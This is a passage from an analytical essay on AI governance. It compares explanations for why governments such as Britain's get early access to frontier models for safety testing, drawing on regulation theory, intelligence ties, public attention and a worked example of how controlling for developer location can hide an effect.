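Several writers doubt that the Brussels effect will extend to AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes between foreign companies voluntarily following EU rules and foreign governments copying them. South Korea's statute may be an example of copying. But Lancieri and colleagues think a broader effect is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a security and industrial policy issue. They describe regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies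 comply or evade it, the government decides whether to pursue them, and companies can then leave the market. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, adds that a developer that finds the EU's rules too annoying can ask the American government for help.

Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) went further, suggesting that geopolitics had already reversed the effect, as the EU slowed its own law and turned to promoting AI. This was premature for frontier models, since the Commission's powers took effect on schedule the following August. But the Commission has not yet used its stronger powers, so the main test of Leicht's argument is still to come.

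Japan could also help separate the effects of market size and market type. If it adopted binding rules and American developers followed them as readily as they follow European ones, its market size would be a better explanation than its coordinated institutions.

### What intelligence agencies can offer

The people best able to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon rely on secret information that the model's developer is not allowed to see. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that, for this reason, only governments can run evaluations related to national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) said the company valued the government testers' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and likely threats. Anthropic has also worked on safeguards against nuclear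 misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

In this exchange, officials get an early look at the model, and the company gets checks it could not buy elsewhere. A civilian regulator can threaten a fine, but it has much less to offer in return for cooperation. If this is why developers share their models, access should be best in countries with strong intelligence agencies that American companies and officials trust, and much of the testing should be secret and focus on weapons and hacking.

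Britain fits this explanation well. In April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. Some of the institute's staff came from intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director that spring, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. The institute published its findings on Mythos within six days of the model's announcement, but it shares much of its other research only with certain companies and parts of government.

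Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that a US intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers. The White House's refusal to publish its testing framework also fits the expected secrecy.

Canada and Australia are the main problem for the explanation based on intelligence ties. Both belong to Five Eyes with Britain and the United States, and an Australian intelligence agency helps Australia's AI safety institute, yet neither government is known to have access to AI models before release. They may lack sufficiently skilled testers. The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, so its advantage could come as much from its resources as from access to secret information.

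Some governments may also test models in secret. France is the best place to look for further evidence on whether security expertise or market type explains the differences, because it has capable intelligence services but not a liberal economy. If developers began giving France's institute early access because of its security expertise, the case for that explanation over market type would be much stronger. Similar news from Canada would be less informative, since both explanations could account for it.

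### Vetoes, cooperation and lawsuits

Political institutions affect how easily a government can pass a law. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people or bodies have to agree and as their views move further apart. An American bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons mainly needs the support of its own MPs.

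The lack of an American federal law on frontier models is roughly what Tsebelis would predict, and senators blocked a bill on compulsory reviews in September 2026. Britain fits the prediction poorly, because Keir Starmer's government had a large majority and a manifesto promise but never introduced the promised law. Having no opponents with a veto makes it possible for ministers to legislate but doesn't give them a reason to. The EU passed the strictest law in the comparison even though the Parliament and a large majority of member governments had to agree.

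The theory is better at explaining which policies last. President Trump could revoke Biden's order in a day because nobody else had to agree. Changing the AI Act requires broad agreement, which helps explain why its powers over general-purpose models survived a year of lobbying for delay.

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compares how British and American regulators used their powers in environmental policy. Vogel found that British officials preferred to negotiate with companies and seldom prosecuted them, while American officials relied more on strict rules and confrontation. Neither country had clearly better environmental results. The British institute's confidential work with developers closely resembles the British style Vogel described. However, the American centre also works by agreement, and Trump praised companies for policing themselves, so federal oversight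 has been much less confrontational than Vogel's account would suggest.

The American system looks more distinctive in its use of lawsuits. In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), Robert Kagan argued that Americans use lawyers and courts to settle many questions that officials settle elsewhere. The administration's plan to challenge state AI laws in court fits this pattern. So does Anthropic's leaked draft bill, under which the government would have had to convince a court before blocking a model. The Evolution Ltd summary lists "litigation-led rule-making" as one of three failures that Jacobides and colleagues warn about.

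American lawsuits cannot show which explanation is right, because Hall and Soskice also expect liberal economies to rely on courts. Britain is a better test. If market type explains the differences, Britain should resemble the United States, but Vogel predicts that it will not. If Britain's proposed powers over AI companies take effect, we can see whether officials bargain quietly with developers or take them to court.

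Wu (2025) gives a reason not to overemphasise formal political structure. American states lead on AI rules while the federal government does relatively little. China is more centralised, but its local governments have also played an important part in implementing and experimenting with AI policy. Wu argues that both countries are moving towards fragmented rules because the technology industry increasingly helps regulate itself. If so, the influence of companies may matter more than the number of bodies that can veto a law.

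### Public attention and changes of government

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got what they wanted when voters paid little attention, partly because politicians depended on managers' expertise. Once the public cared, politicians had more reason to resist managers. This predicts weak AI rules while voters pay little attention to the subject and stronger ones after a scandal.

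France's behaviour before the joint paper of November 2023 supports the first half of this explanation. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models about 18 months earlier. Mistral was founded between that proposal and the joint paper, and its allies made their case in technical negotiations that few voters followed. Australia supports the second half. Its government promised a new regulator within months of learning that an OpenAI model had reached private health files.

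California's SB 1047 is harder to explain, because the bill got plenty of publicity and the industry still won. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor with concerns that it might harm innovation, and he vetoed it under "immense pressure", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which is critical of the industry. Perhaps the debate was mainly among people who worked in technology. The White House accord of September 2026 came when public worry was much wider, yet it had no penalties. Public attention may push leaders to take visible steps that are not binding.

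Leicht thinks attention has the opposite effect on rules from abroad. In his view, a foreign regulator does best when mid-level officials settle the details unnoticed, because publicity encourages American politicians to defend American companies. He and Culpepper could both be right, since they consider different voters. Australians who are angry about their health records make it easier for their government to be strict, while Americans who resent European rules make it easier for companies to resist them.

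Changes of leadership explain some of the timing. Kraus attributes much of the move away from AI safety in 2025 to Trump's return, though he notes that France had changed its position before then. The G7's statement on AI that year did not contain the word "safety". But a change of leadership doesn't explain why Trump himself changed course while in office and set up his own testing scheme after Anthropic announced Mythos.

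In Britain, leadership seems to have mattered most at the beginning. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street in 2023, before they promised early access. Fortune (2025) reported that under Labour the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although its chair insisted that it had always concentrated on security. The institute has kept its access through two changes of prime minister. Leaders probably influence what testers study and whether Parliament gets a bill more than they influence developers' willingness to cooperate.

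Market type cannot explain these shifts, because a country's economic institutions barely change in two years. Separating the effects of leadership and public attention is harder, since we would need a change of government without a scandal. Britain in 2024 came close. But lobbying out of public view might explain why Labour lost interest in its promised law within a year, which neither a new leader nor a public outcry explains very well.

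### Does a liberal economy produce frontier developers?

Market type could affect oversight partly through location. Hall and Soskice argue that liberal economies are better at radical innovation, meaning entirely new products or major changes in how firms make things, while coordinated economies are better at incremental innovation, the steady improvement of existing products. A German machine-tool maker benefits from experienced workers who expect to stay and investors who will wait. A company trying something completely new may need to hire specialists quickly, lay them off if the idea fails, and raise a lot of money from investors betting on a very large return.

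Frontier developers look like a good example of the second kind of company. They poach one another's researchers and spend large sums before they know what a model will be able to do. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. The figure for China was $12.4 billion, although this leaves out much of the money the Chinese state directs.

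The evidence for the general claim is much weaker than this example suggests. Hall and Soskice compared patent data for only Germany and the United States. Mark Zachary Taylor's *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004) tested the claim on more countries and found that support for it depended heavily on including the United States. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009) found that the pattern varied by industry. Witt and Jackson (2016) found that countries could do well in radically innovative industries with a mixture of liberal and coordinated institutions. Bartha calls the results of this research "controversial".

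According to Bartha, Soskice later classed the United States separately because of its unique role in producing disruptive innovations. If Soskice is right, we can infer little about liberal economies in general from the location of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Market type may have helped leading AI developers emerge, but the history of AI also suggests that it was probably one cause among several. Canadian universities did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind today's models, but Canada has no leading developer. DeepMind began in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Both cases suggest that the size of American companies and the money available to them mattered at least as much as a liberal economy. China, which is neither liberal nor coordinated in Hall and Soskice's sense, has also produced strong developers.

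### Why controlling for location could hide the effect

If market type influences where developers arise, and governments get better access when developers are nearby, then location is a mediator, meaning that part of the effect of market type passes through it. Comparing host countries only with other hosts, and non-hosts only with non-hosts, would remove that part of the effect.

In an invented example with 100 countries of each type, market type affects access only because liberal economies are more likely to host a leading developer. Of the countries that host one, 90% get access, compared with 20% of the others, so more liberal economies than coordinated ones get access.

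| | Liberal | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that host a leading developer | 40 | 10 |
| Hosts with access | 36 | 9 |
| Countries that do not host one | 60 | 90 |
| Non-hosts with access | 12 | 18 |
| Total with access | 48 | 27 |

Overall, 48% of liberal economies have access, compared with 27% of coordinated ones, and this difference of 21 percentage points comes entirely from market type. But in both types of economy, the rate is 90% among hosts and 20% among non-hosts. Someone who controlled for host status would therefore find no difference and might wrongly conclude that market type was irrelevant.

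Controlling for location can also create a false difference. This could happen if strong defence research both made a country more likely to host a developer and helped its government get access. A coordinated economy that hosts a developer despite its less favourable institutions would then tend to have unusually strong defence research. If we compared it with liberal hosts, we might attribute its better access to coordination when it came from defence research.

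Whether to control for the location of leading developers depends on the question. A Canadian minister who wants better access next year cannot easily bring a leading developer to Canada, so it makes sense to compare Canada with other countries that have none. Someone asking whether economic institutions matter over several decades should not control for location, because institutions may affect where developers locate.

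Controlling for location in this comparison means leaving out the United States. Seven of the eight countries in the earlier statistical test remain, and only Britain has regular access. Chance alone would place that country among the three remaining liberal economies three times in seven, so the p-value is still 0.43. The data therefore cannot show whether market type has a direct effect, and they are even less suited to measuring an indirect effect through location.
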